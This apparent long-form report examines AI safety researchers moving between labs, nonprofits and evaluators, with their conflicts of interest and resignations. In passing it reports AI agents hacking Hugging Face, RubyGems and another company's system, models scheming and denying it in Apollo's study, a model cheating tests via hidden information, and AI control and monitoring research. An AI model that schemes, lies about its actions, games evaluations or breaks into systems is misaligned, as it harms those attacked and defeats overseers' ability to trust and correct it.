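Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, and that it was greater for the company's leaders, who have more shares and more influence. But he said the money was too much to turn down casually. He might donate some of it, and he also wanted security, the freedom to fund his own projects, and the means to help his family and perhaps raise children. He planned to accept the shares for now and reconsider if his role or the wider situation changed.

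Another Anthropic employee was less worried about being biased by their shares in the company. They couldn't remember ever thinking about the shares when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money, and they had made a legally binding pledge to give half of them to charity. They thought that friends, colleagues and the wish to keep a prestigious job were much larger sources of bias. Many colleagues also planned to donate to similar causes, so those causes would benefit from Anthropic's success whether or not this employee held any shares.

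A reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no particular reason to trust such assurances.

The reader has the stronger case. People can rarely detect this kind of bias in themselves, so an employee's memory of their own motives is weak evidence. The argument about donations, if correct, makes the conflict larger, because staff then want the company to succeed for the sake of charities as well as themselves. Donation matching increases the conflict further. As Anthropic staff described the scheme, the company gives relatively early employees three dollars for each dollar they donate, on up to half of their equity, and gives later employees one dollar, on up to a quarter. The point about social pressure is a good one, but it's a reason to guard against that pressure too.

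It is less clear how labs should respond. Carlsmith discussed paying either all staff or only safety staff in cash instead of shares. If a lab expected safety staff to give up their shares without compensation, they would take a large pay cut, and researchers who care about both safety and money might choose to build more powerful models instead. Cash of equal value would avoid this and seems the best of the options he raised. It would also make safety staff more credible to outsiders. But another commenter suggested it might make them less credible inside the company, because an employee who argues for a costly delay may be more persuasive if she would lose money too.

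### The dispute over recommending lab jobs

80,000 Hours sums up its view of lab jobs as "it's complicated". It suggests considering jobs in safety research, some kinds of policy work, computer security and designing rules for releasing models. It advises people to avoid jobs that mainly help a lab succeed, such as sales, fundraising or building more powerful models, unless they greatly trust the lab's leadership.

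One critic complained that 80,000 Hours' own job board didn't follow this distinction. It listed IT support and product engineering jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, without warning applicants about the labs' records. According to the critic, 80,000 Hours removed one listing but kept similar ones.

Some critics oppose safety jobs at labs too. They argue that most safety research there either improves the next product or gives the company an excuse to keep building larger models, while the hardest problems remain unsolved. A new employee has little power to change the company's direction and may not see the information that a whistleblower would need. The critics also doubt that a lab is a good place to learn, since anyone who can pass its interviews could probably do good research elsewhere.

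80,000 Hours concedes part of this in its article, calling the risk of speeding up dangerous AI a powerful reason not to work at a lab. It also rejects the common excuse that someone else would do the job anyway. If a lab picks you over the next candidate, you would probably do the job better, which is bad if the work is harmful. 80,000 Hours isn't neutral, however. It discloses that Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in the company.

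In 2026, Todd still regarded the labs as some of the best places for technical safety research, partly because their staff can put the results into practice. But he told The Cognitive Revolution that people should question their motives if they conclude that the best way to help the world is to take a well-paid job at a famous company. He wanted anyone joining a lab to have a concrete plan and a reason it had to be carried out there. He also recommended that they write down in advance what would make them reconsider, and keep close friends who would challenge them.

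Todd and Labenz also discussed an argument, which Labenz thought came from Redwood, that even at a reckless company, a few employees who cared about safety could take easy precautions that nobody else would bother with. Todd thought such a job was worth considering for a few unusual people, but doubted that most could bear to work for a company whose mission they rejected. He said that pretty much everyone at OpenAI who was especially concerned about safety had left. That must be an exaggeration, since OpenAI still has safety staff, but several senior members of its main safety team did resign in spring 2024.

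He attributed much of the disagreement to how likely people think a catastrophe is. Those who expect one, and see no hope in safety research, think the only solution is to stop developing AI. Those who think AI is coming anyway, and will probably turn out all right, are keener on lab jobs. Hubinger and Carlsmith don't fit this neatly. Hubinger described himself as pessimistic and concluded that this made risky bets more attractive, including building advanced models to study them. People's views seem to depend more on whether they think safety research can work in time and whether they think governments could agree to a pause.

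### What the nonprofits lose

A small organisation can lose much of its experience when one person leaves. If the most senior of a nonprofit's ten researchers leaves, it loses a tenth of its research staff and perhaps the person who trained half of the others. Roger's experience suggests how much colleagues can value such people. After a year at a lab, he still called working with Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris at Redwood an "amazing opportunity". He could still talk to them from Anthropic, but he found that confidentiality made it harder for people inside and outside labs to talk regularly.

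Some researchers who leave nonprofits or funders don't join labs. Tom Davidson also left Carlsmith's former team at Open Philanthropy, moving to Forethought in early 2025, and Lukas Finnveden left the funder for Redwood that summer. Carlsmith notes that before leaving, the two had developed much of their work on how AI might help someone stage a coup, and that Forethought eventually published it.

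The other moves aren't clear examples of people abandoning projects either. Hubinger planned to continue his main line of theoretical research at Anthropic, although he warned that he might switch to something completely different. Roger went there to pursue ideas that came partly from Redwood. Projects may still end when people leave, and researchers announcing a new job are more likely to mention the work they are taking with them than the work they are dropping.

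The evidence that nonprofits need more people is stronger than the evidence that departures are the cause. Labenz said on The Cognitive Revolution that METR was desperate to hire because models were improving faster than it could measure them.

Carlsmith saw a real concern in too many safety researchers working at Anthropic. They might come to think alike or become reluctant to criticise the company, and the field would suffer more if the company went wrong. He joined Anthropic anyway. He also negotiated what he could publish. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He keeps its communications staff informally updated about his plans to write about AI. These terms are generous, but he still expected some friction, and a less prominent recruit might not think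 to ask for them.

Labs may also influence what people study before they join. Anthropic's fellows work on questions that match the company's research priorities, so a newcomer who hopes for a job there has a reason to learn its methods and adopt its interests. This might draw people away from theoretical work or from research that could embarrass a lab, but that is still conjecture. One reader told Roger they worried that his idea of good safety research might gradually shift towards whatever Anthropic did. The reader suggested that he publish his criteria before he started, so that he could later tell whether he had changed his mind for good reasons. Roger replied that he had a long private document that he had shared with people he trusted.

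Nonprofits can also influence which topics the labs study. Redwood helped pioneer research on controlling misbehaving AI models, and Anthropic now has mentors for fellows who want to work on it.

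## Why do lab researchers leave for independent groups?

Safety researchers who leave labs are often no more frightened of AI than the colleagues who stay. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Two current Anthropic employees, including Evan Hubinger, who had joined from MIRI, publicly confirmed some of what he said, according to Fortune (2026). Another employee told colleagues in a group chat that Coxon's comments were "what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

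Researchers usually leave because they come to think they can do less good from inside a lab. New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. 不懂经 (2026) points out in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a Chinese commentary on the interviews, that the eight already knew about the risks when they joined, and that some joined because of them. They later lost trust in the companies and the people running them.

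### Reasons for going independent

Most researchers who leave have several reasons, but one tends to matter most. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021 mainly to work on more theoretical questions in AI alignment, and founded ARC to pursue them. At OpenAI he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which improved the company's products within a few years. A mathematical explanation of how neural networks behave might never improve a product, so a lab has less reason to fund one.

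In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving recalls that he left DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute expecting to give up technical safety research and advise policymakers instead. But the institute started its own technical research, including work on controlling models that misbehave. No developer had such controls in place at the time, so one team had to simulate the defences while another attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed broadly similar monitoring systems. Irving is turning to alignment next.

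Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to measure AI risks from outside the company. OpenAI tests its own models too, but outsiders have little reason to trust a company's account of whether its product is dangerous. Her work at METR hasn't reassured her. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* quotes her telling people who assume the experts must have things under control that she is one of those experts and they don't.

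Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 after he lost trust in its leaders' ability to manage superintelligent systems, according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*. He also wanted to speak freely. His nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, later published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one of its two endings, kill nearly everyone. Lab employees sometimes voice similar fears, but one who wanted to publish such a forecast would have to consider how investors, regulators and managers might read it.

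Miles Brundage said he left OpenAI in October 2024 to publish more freely, to be less biased, and to work on problems that affect the whole industry. He had advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were ready for AI that matches people at most tasks, and concluded that neither was. He then founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier labs and works out how they should be done.

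Brundage's departure also shows how reorganisations can push people out. OpenAI broke up his AGI Readiness team as he left, moving its economists under the company's chief economist and dividing the rest among other teams, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with him on policy, left a few weeks later, having come to believe she could pursue the same mission more effectively outside OpenAI. The company had also disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, after both its leaders left that May.

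Some people resign over a particular decision, whether or not they have an independent group to go to. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes a former employee's objection to a deal that gave the Pentagon access to Google's AI. He had sent a proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it. Senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't sign. By his account, Google then signed a contract with no restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and he felt he could not stay in good conscience. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over its plans for advertising and the risk that ChatGPT would manipulate its users, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

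### Benton and Engels join METR

Two safety researchers left labs for METR in late August 2026. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, and about a week later Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team. Both left before Coxon resigned, so his resignation can't have caused their departures, though it did affect when they explained their reasons. Benton had meant to write about his decision later and in more detail.

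Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that every frontier lab, including Anthropic, spends too little on safety because falling behind its competitors would hurt it too much. He thinks luck is part of why Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as the one in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

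Benton wants to limit how fast AI improves, and thinks that even holding progress at today's pace could be a win. He believes people could build the technical means to do this, but labs that agreed to slow down together might break antitrust law. Governments also lack the political will, and he doubts they will find it while nobody outside the labs can see what is happening at the frontier. A lab could lose control of its systems, or its AI could start improving itself very rapidly, without the public knowing.

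So he wants to demonstrate that independent checks are possible, in the hope of changing the labs' incentives. He also wants the public to demand several things of them:

- more information about how fast capabilities are growing and how close the labs are to AI that can improve itself
- stricter reporting of safety incidents and near misses
- safety policies that meet a minimum standard, with outside assessors to confirm that the labs follow them

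Good evidence supports Benton's claim that the public can't see what is happening. According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face was much larger and more severe than first reported, and independent researchers later found other incidents that they say OpenAI had kept quiet about. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, describes two more late disclosures. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May, but the public learned of it only on the day Benton published his post. Two days before his post, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had broken into an outside company's system in January.

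The Anthropic case also shows a problem with his plan. The company said it had "identified" the January incident, which suggests that it may not have known about the break-in for much of that time. Outside assessors who rely on a lab's own summaries would have missed it too. To find such incidents before the lab does, they would need to search its records themselves, and Anthropic's review eventually covered about 481 million transcripts.

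It's less clear that governments would require independent checks once they had been shown to be possible. METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI brought them in. A successful check might persuade politicians that regulation is practical, or that voluntary cooperation works well enough. Two days before Benton's post, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, including independent assessments and incident reporting. That lends his optimism some support, but a company can favor regulation in general and still oppose the details of a particular bill.

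According to Benton, his manager, Hubinger, thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. Hubinger has worked on the problem for almost a decade and concluded that he should be close to the most advanced models. Benton is also afraid of human extinction, but he concluded that he should leave. They could both be right, because Hubinger's team needs access to Anthropic's models, while people who hold labs to account need the public to believe that they don't answer to a lab.

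Benton writes that many safety researchers feel trapped because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but less conscientious people may replace them if they stop. The worry about being replaced is less persuasive than it sounds because, although a lab suffers when it loses a good safety researcher, that researcher may be more valuable to an evaluator with a few dozen staff than to a company with thousands.

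Engels had enjoyed his work at DeepMind, and some of his friends and family found the move strange. He explained it by saying he thought there was a "terrifying chance" that AI would cause immense harm within five years, though he couldn't say how likely that was. He worried most about AI systems building more capable successors before anyone knows how to keep those successors reliably safe, and he wanted AI development to slow down enough for researchers to learn how.

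He also turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express's *‘We need more time’* (2026). He chose METR while he still had a job at a third leading lab, which is unusually good evidence that he preferred independent work, though only about one person.

Much of what Engels plans to do at METR could also be done by a lab's safety team. He wants to study where misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) comes from during training, whether current protections are good enough, and whether the field is on track to solve the problem. A lab would want those answers too. But if he found that the field was not on track, a lab's leaders, unlike METR's, would have a reason to delay or play down the result.

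Engels will probably find the question about training the hardest to study from outside a lab. METR doesn't train frontier models, so he will have to rely on openly available models or on what the labs let him see. By leaving DeepMind, he may give up some of the best evidence in exchange for more freedom to report what he finds.

Other recent leavers have taken jobs outside research and evaluation. Bilal Chughtai, who also worked on AGI safety at DeepMind, announced his resignation in mid-September. His next job is to get more people working on catastrophic risk, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026). If he helps ten good researchers enter the field, their work could easily outweigh the loss of his own, although it would be hard to know how many of them would have joined anyway.

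### What leavers can say about their old employers

A lab can limit what former employees say in two main ways. A confidentiality agreement stops them from revealing secrets, such as how the lab trained an unreleased model, and a non-disparagement agreement stops them from criticising the lab even when they reveal nothing secret. Suppose a former employee believes that managers cut short the safety tests on a new model. If she has signed only a confidentiality agreement, she can say that the lab rushes its tests but can't publish the results. If she has also signed a non-disparagement agreement, she can't do either.

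Until May 2024, OpenAI strongly pressured departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that the company's exit papers banned criticism for life and forbade people from mentioning the ban. Employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Most people would reasonably regard this equity as past pay, so the company was in effect threatening to take back wages.

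Kokotajlo refused to sign. He told the New York Times that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, and that he had been prepared to lose all of it. We should take his concerns seriously because he was willing to lose that much to be able to speak, though this doesn't make his forecasts more accurate. The same terms may have kept other people quiet, and nobody outside OpenAI could have known whether they were silent because of the terms or because they had no complaints.

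OpenAI withdrew the terms within days of Piper's report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then told former employees that they would keep their shares whether or not they had signed, and released them from the ban on criticism unless it was mutual. Anthropic also released former staff from some non-disparagement agreements that year.

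In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked labs to stop banning criticism about risks and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the company's board, regulators and independent experts. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate, because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks that worried them didn't involve any crime. But according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, most of OpenAI's employees seemed content at the time, and jobs there were still highly sought after.

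The law has since changed a little. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can investigate it, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. In the European Union, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

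The California law would have given most of the people in this section little protection. It covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so he might not have qualified. The law also protects reports to officials and managers, but the best-known leavers spoke publicly. Someone who posts confidential test results on X would probably still face a lawsuit.

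These duties may partly explain why resignation statements contain so few new facts. Benton describes incidents at the labs by linking to reports that METR and Anthropic had already published. He adds his impression that many of his former colleagues are terrified, which outsiders can't check. We can't tell whether he knew of anything worse that he wasn't free to mention. This uncertainty supports his case for outside checks, because an assessor with permission to publish could report things that even a sincere former employee may have to leave out.

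### Are resignation letters really cover letters?

The journalist Jacob Silverman took a more cynical view in the New York Times, arguing that these resignation letters serve as cover letters, because most of the people who leave go on to work for rival labs. If so, readers should treat a researcher's warning about one company as marketing, meant to show the next employer that the researcher has a conscience.

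Jan Leike comes closest to this description. When he resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month he joined Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission" (Fortune, 2024). But Leike was already one of the best-known safety researchers and hardly needed a letter to get an interview. If he sincerely thought OpenAI neglected safety, a rival that promised to take it more seriously was an obvious place to go.

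Andrea Vallone, who led research at OpenAI on how ChatGPT should respond to users in emotional distress, also left around the end of 2025 and joined Leike's team at Anthropic. She didn't publicly attack OpenAI when she left, so her move supports the claim that leavers join rivals but not the one about letters.

The table shows where she and ten other well-known leavers went next.

| Researcher | Lab they left | When | What they did next |
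|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI | May 2024 | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a new lab |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | Joined Anthropic |
| John Schulman | OpenAI | August 2024 | Joined Anthropic |
| Andrea Vallone | OpenAI | Around the end of 2025 | Joined Anthropic |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | April 2024 | Founded the AI Futures Project |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | October 2024 | Worked independently, then founded AVERI |
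| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind | August 2026 | Joined METR |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic | August 2026 | Joined METR |
| Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind | September 2026 | Chose work to bring more people into the field |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | Planned to study poetry |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | Announced no new job |

Four of the eleven went to another lab. Of the eight who publicly criticised the labs or warned about AI around the time they left, only Leike joined another lab. The other seven were Kokotajlo, Brundage, Engels, Benton, Chughtai, Sharma and Coxon. The sample is small, limited to people who made the news, and weighted towards those who joined independent groups, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all safety researchers join rivals. But it includes most of the famous resignations, which are the ones Silverman needs to explain.

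Silverman's claim is better supported for leavers in general. Zeki's data on Google DeepMind, which Fortune reported in August 2026, imply that 60% of departing researchers and advanced engineers went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Most of these people probably left without publishing anything. He wrongly applies what is true of this large group to the much smaller group who write letters.

Engels and Benton also published their explanations too late to help them get hired at METR, where they already had jobs. Such an explanation could still help someone later by impressing donors or publishers, but that is a much weaker claim.

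Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, warned in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril". He planned to study poetry and become "invisible", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions at Anthropic, but he didn't say what had happened, so the letter isn't much use as evidence about the company.

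Coxon's career fits Silverman's theory at first and then contradicts it. He worked at OpenAI from 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026, and quit about four months later without announcing a new job. The Associated Press (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The attention might help him get work at a nonprofit or a newspaper, but few labs would be eager to hire someone who had just accused two of them of gambling with people's lives. He may still join another lab, which would support Silverman's theory.

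Some researchers leave without a plan for what to do next. 不懂经 quotes one whose first three steps were to decide not to take part, resign and tell people, and whose fourth was "no idea".

### What leavers give up and what they keep

Researchers who leave a lab normally keep only their vested equity, so the date they leave can matter as much as how long they stayed. Coxon resigned about two months before his Anthropic equity was due to vest, according to Rai, so he left without it. He may still have shares from his years at OpenAI.

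Leaving is also more expensive than it was a few years ago. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to sell shares to the public within the next year. Former employees may soon be able to sell vested shares that have been hard to sell until now, but they miss out on whatever they would have earned by staying. Suppose a researcher leaves one year into a four-year grant of $4 million in shares, which vest in equal yearly parts, and the share price then doubles. She keeps shares now worth $2 million and has given up shares worth $6 million.

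Google DeepMind's employees face a simpler choice, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, is already public. Engels could sell any vested Alphabet shares and know what they were worth. The offers he rejected from Anthropic and OpenAI are harder to value, because they probably included equity that could rise a great deal. METR has no equity to offer.

Researchers who leave also lose access to unreleased models and internal data, and can no longer talk as easily with the people who build the models. They keep their skills, their reputations and a general understanding of how a lab works, which may be more useful to a small evaluator than to the lab they left. But confidentiality limits how much of their knowledge they can use. For example, Benton may remember where Anthropic's safety work was weakest, but his duty of confidentiality could stop him from telling his new colleagues.

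## What happens when evaluators' staff join the labs they assess?

An evaluator's employee who joins a lab brings confidential knowledge about the evaluator. Benton can't tell METR what he remembers about Anthropic, but a METR researcher who joined Anthropic would know what METR's unpublished tests contain and where they are weakest. She might also have assessed Anthropic too leniently in the months before she left, because she wanted the job.

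There seems to be no public evidence that evaluators' staff who joined a lab they had assessed gave it their former employer's tests or softened a report on it. But the known moves are few and badly documented, and nobody appears to have checked them.

### The known cases

| Person | Evaluator | Lab | When they moved | What they had worked on at the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mikita Balesni | Apollo Research | OpenAI | After July 2025 | Tests for scheming in models from several labs, including OpenAI |
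| Tomek Korbak | UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI | After August 2025 | Control methods and safety cases |
| Daniel Ziegler | METR | Anthropic | Around 2025 | The length of task that models can complete, including Anthropic's |
| William Saunders | METR | Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unnamed employee | Apollo Research | Google DeepMind | Unknown | Unknown |

Mikita Balesni is the clearest case of someone joining a lab whose models he had tested. He was a founding member of Apollo, where he studied scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers don't want. For *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), he and his colleagues gave models a goal and let them discover that their developers planned to get in the way of it. Five of the six models schemed in at least one test, including OpenAI's o1, which usually kept denying what it had done when the researchers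 questioned it.

Apollo also tests OpenAI's models before release. Its results appear in OpenAI's safety reports for o1, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to *Marius Hobbhahn*, the Foresight Institute's profile of Apollo's chief executive. The exact date of Balesni's move isn't public, so it's unclear which of these tests Apollo ran while he still worked there.

According to MATS's *Tomek Korbak*, Korbak trained models to be honest at Anthropic before joining an evaluator, the UK AI Security Institute, where he worked on control and safety cases. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. He posted about the institute's research until August 2025, and a later profile describes him as monitoring AI agents at OpenAI. He may never have tested an OpenAI model for the institute, because people can develop methods for safety cases without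 evaluating any company's product.

OpenAI dismissed Balesni and Korbak around the start of October 2026, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. They dispute the accusation.

Besides Ziegler, METR has lost Saunders, who had earlier been on OpenAI's alignment team. METR's *William Saunders* lists him as former technical staff, and Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has since named him among the experienced safety researchers at Anthropic. A critic of evaluators also mentioned knowing of an Apollo employee who went to Google DeepMind, but gave no name, date or job title.

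Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 raises similar questions, although he didn't change employers. The Foundation also put him on the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. His evaluations for the US government had included tests of models' abilities that matter for national security. He had previously been a board member and technical adviser at METR but no longer has any role there, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*.

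### Goodfire and Mechanize

Two of Apollo's co-founders left for Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Apollo hadn't assessed Goodfire, so nobody at Apollo could have won a job there by reporting favorably on its models. Critics instead object that Goodfire uses its research to make AI more powerful. Goodfire describes its mission as building "safe and powerful AI", and its defenders reply that people should judge it by its research. Goodfire has since become an evaluator itself. In November 2026, OpenAI chose Goodfire and Apollo as two of four outside assessors, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

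Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI and makes difficult tests for models. In April 2025, three of its researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, founded Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents. The company's stated aim is to automate all work. On X, one of Epoch's directors jokingly called the launch a communications crisis.

The founders of Mechanize didn't join a lab, but labs are the natural customers for the training material it makes. The founders had spent years learning what AI systems can't yet do, which a company needs to know to sell such material. Donors who had paid for that research as a public service could reasonably feel annoyed, even if the founders took nothing confidential with them.

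### Softer findings in hope of a job

A tester can help a future employer without lying. She can call a failure an unusual case, drop a test that was going badly for the lab, or accept the lab's explanation after one email instead of three. She and her colleagues may not notice that she is doing it.

To find out whether an evaluator had been lenient towards a lab because she hoped to work there, an investigator would compare her reports on that lab with her reports on other labs, and with her colleagues' reports on the same lab. If she was lenient only towards her future employer, and only in the months before she left, the hope of a job would be the most likely explanation. Old drafts would also show which criticisms were removed before publication and who removed them.

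With AI models it's sometimes hard to say which result is lenient. In the METR paper that Ziegler worked on, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete longer tasks than any other model tested. An investor might read that as praise and a regulator as a warning. Tests for scheming are easier to interpret, since no lab wants its model to fail them.

OpenAI hired Balesni even though his paper was bad publicity for the company. A lab that wants a good safety team has a reason to recruit testers who find serious flaws, so an ambitious tester might do better by being strict. But this is only one case, and a lab might make an exception for someone well known. A junior tester with no famous papers might reasonably guess that being agreeable would help them more.

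Even evaluators who don't want jobs at labs have a reason to be lenient, because they need the labs' cooperation. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), critics doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic when it relies on the company's cooperation. The critic who mentioned the Apollo employee says insiders have told him they can't criticise labs publicly without losing access to the labs' models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, made a similar point to CNBC (2026). He thinks it matters both who pays an auditor and whether the auditor would lose its business after an unfavourable report.

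These pressures would exist even if no one at an evaluator ever wanted to work at a lab. They affect the whole organisation all the time, not just the few people who spend a few months hoping for a lab job. So even if every METR report on Anthropic were mild, that would be little evidence about whether job-seeking had influenced them.

### Evidence from credit-rating agencies

Finance offers better evidence about job-seeking. Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a company is to repay its debts, and their analysts sometimes leave to work for a company they have rated. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia compared the ratings these analysts gave their future employers with other agencies' ratings of the same companies.

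Suppose two competing agencies have always given a company the same grade. In the year before an analyst at one agency goes to work for the company, her agency's grade rises one step above the other's. The company's finances can't easily explain the gap, because both agencies are grading the same finances.

Cornaggia and her co-authors found that credit-rating analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before they moved. They found no evidence that the same analysts inflated other companies' ratings, so the analysts weren't simply lenient with everyone. Market prices also suggested that the inflated ratings had become a less reliable guide to whether the companies would repay their debts.

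The study shows that trained professionals with reputations to protect can favour a future employer, but it doesn't show that AI evaluators do so to the same extent. Companies usually pay for their own credit ratings, and a better rating lowers their borrowing costs. Apollo charges the parties it works for, but METR takes no payment for risk assessments. A mild report may also be worth less to a lab than a good rating is to a borrower. The critic quoted above, who thinks evaluations do more harm than good, knows of no model that a lab had to delay or restrict because of an outside evaluation.

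Evaluators also tend to work in teams and publish with many co-authors, which makes it harder for one person to shift the result. This protection is modest, because a team may rely on one senior member to interpret an unexpected result.

Nobody could repeat the study with AI evaluators. Ratings agencies grade thousands of companies on nearly the same scale, whereas METR and Apollo run different tests on a few dozen models, and only about five of their staff are known to have left for labs. Even a strong bias might not show up in so little data. It therefore makes sense for evaluators to guard against such bias without waiting for proof, for example with a cooling-off period.

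### Knowledge of unpublished tests

Evaluators keep some tests private so that labs can't train their models on the answers. A former employee could undo this by handing over the tasks, describing them well enough for her new colleagues to write similar ones, or mentioning which kinds of cheating the scoring software doesn't detect.

The best evidence of a leak would come from comparing scores on old private tests with scores on new ones. Suppose a lab's model scores 60% on both an evaluator's private tasks and a fresh set of equal difficulty. One of the evaluator's employees then joins the lab. A year later, the lab's next model scores 85% on the old tasks but 65% on another fresh set. The 20-point gap suggests that the lab trained the model on something close to the old tasks. If no other lab's models show a gap, the new employee is one plausible source of the leak.

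Test material can also reach a lab or its model without help from a former evaluator employee. Unless an evaluator runs a model on its own computers, the lab may be able to record the tasks as the model attempts them. Models can also find the answers themselves. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR found an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult tests by getting at hidden information. To blame a particular person, investigators would need records of who had opened the task files and, ideally, of what the lab had trained on.

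Confidentiality agreements work better for things a person can copy, such as files and answers, than for general knowledge. Someone who has spent two years designing tests for deception still knows what testers look for after she changes jobs. The evaluator she left can replace its tasks, but it can't easily change its whole approach to testing for deception.

A former evaluator's general knowledge can be harmless or even useful in a lab. If she uses it to help the lab find deception it would otherwise have missed, everyone benefits. But if she helps train a model until it passes the tests she remembers, the model may only have learned to hide its deception better. She might find it hard to tell which she was doing, since the model's scores would improve either way.

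An evaluator's employee may also know secrets that belong to other labs. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used these models themselves, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A researcher who had seen all of it and then joined Google would know non-public information about the other three companies.

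METR gives information about unreleased models only to the people who need it, which limits what a researcher could reveal after joining a lab. But that lab's competitors might become more cautious even if the researcher revealed nothing. If OpenAI gave METR less information after a METR researcher left for Google, METR's next report would be worse, and readers might not find out why.

### Friends on both sides

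People who have worked together for years often stay friends, and when one of them joins a lab, the other may have to assess that friend's work. Balesni had been at Apollo since its beginning, and his former colleagues there tested models for the company he had joined. An evaluator might give a friend's team the benefit of the doubt, or warn the friend about a bad result early enough for the lab to prepare a reply.

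The timing of any leniency would help investigators tell whether it came from job-seeking or friendship. Leniency from a tester who wants a job at the lab should appear before she leaves the evaluator and end when she goes, while leniency from former colleagues who like her should begin after she joins the lab. Investigators could also check whether conclusions changed after private conversations, and whether testers who didn't know her reached harsher conclusions from the same results.

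Without such evidence, people disagree about how much to infer from a friendship. One defender of evaluators said he had lived with people he disagreed with and would contradict in public. The critic he was answering accepted that friends can disagree, but thought they were still more likely than strangers to agree. The critic added that outsiders have to rely on such clues because organisations reveal so little about how they make decisions.

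The critic is right that a friendship makes bias somewhat more likely. That is a reason to have someone else review the work, but not nearly enough reason to dismiss a finding.

Personal contacts can also make an evaluation tougher. If the lab permits it, a former evaluator who works there can tell outside evaluators which records exist and whom to ask. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR when METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The investigation embarrassed OpenAI, and the report disclosed the scale of the attack despite any contact between the two sides.

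### The loss of experienced staff

Even if nobody leaks anything or softens a report, an evaluator that loses a good researcher can do less testing. Barnes told Business Insider that METR had struggled to hire enough researchers because of a shortage of talent, not money. METR had about 35 employees at the time, according to Business Standard's report of her comments, and by October 2026 it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. One resignation could matter a great deal to a team as small as the one METR assigned to the Hugging Face investigation, which CNBC reported was two employees and a contractor.

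METR's finances support Barnes' claim. On 14 August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. In all of 2024, it received $13.6 million in contributions, according to CNBC.

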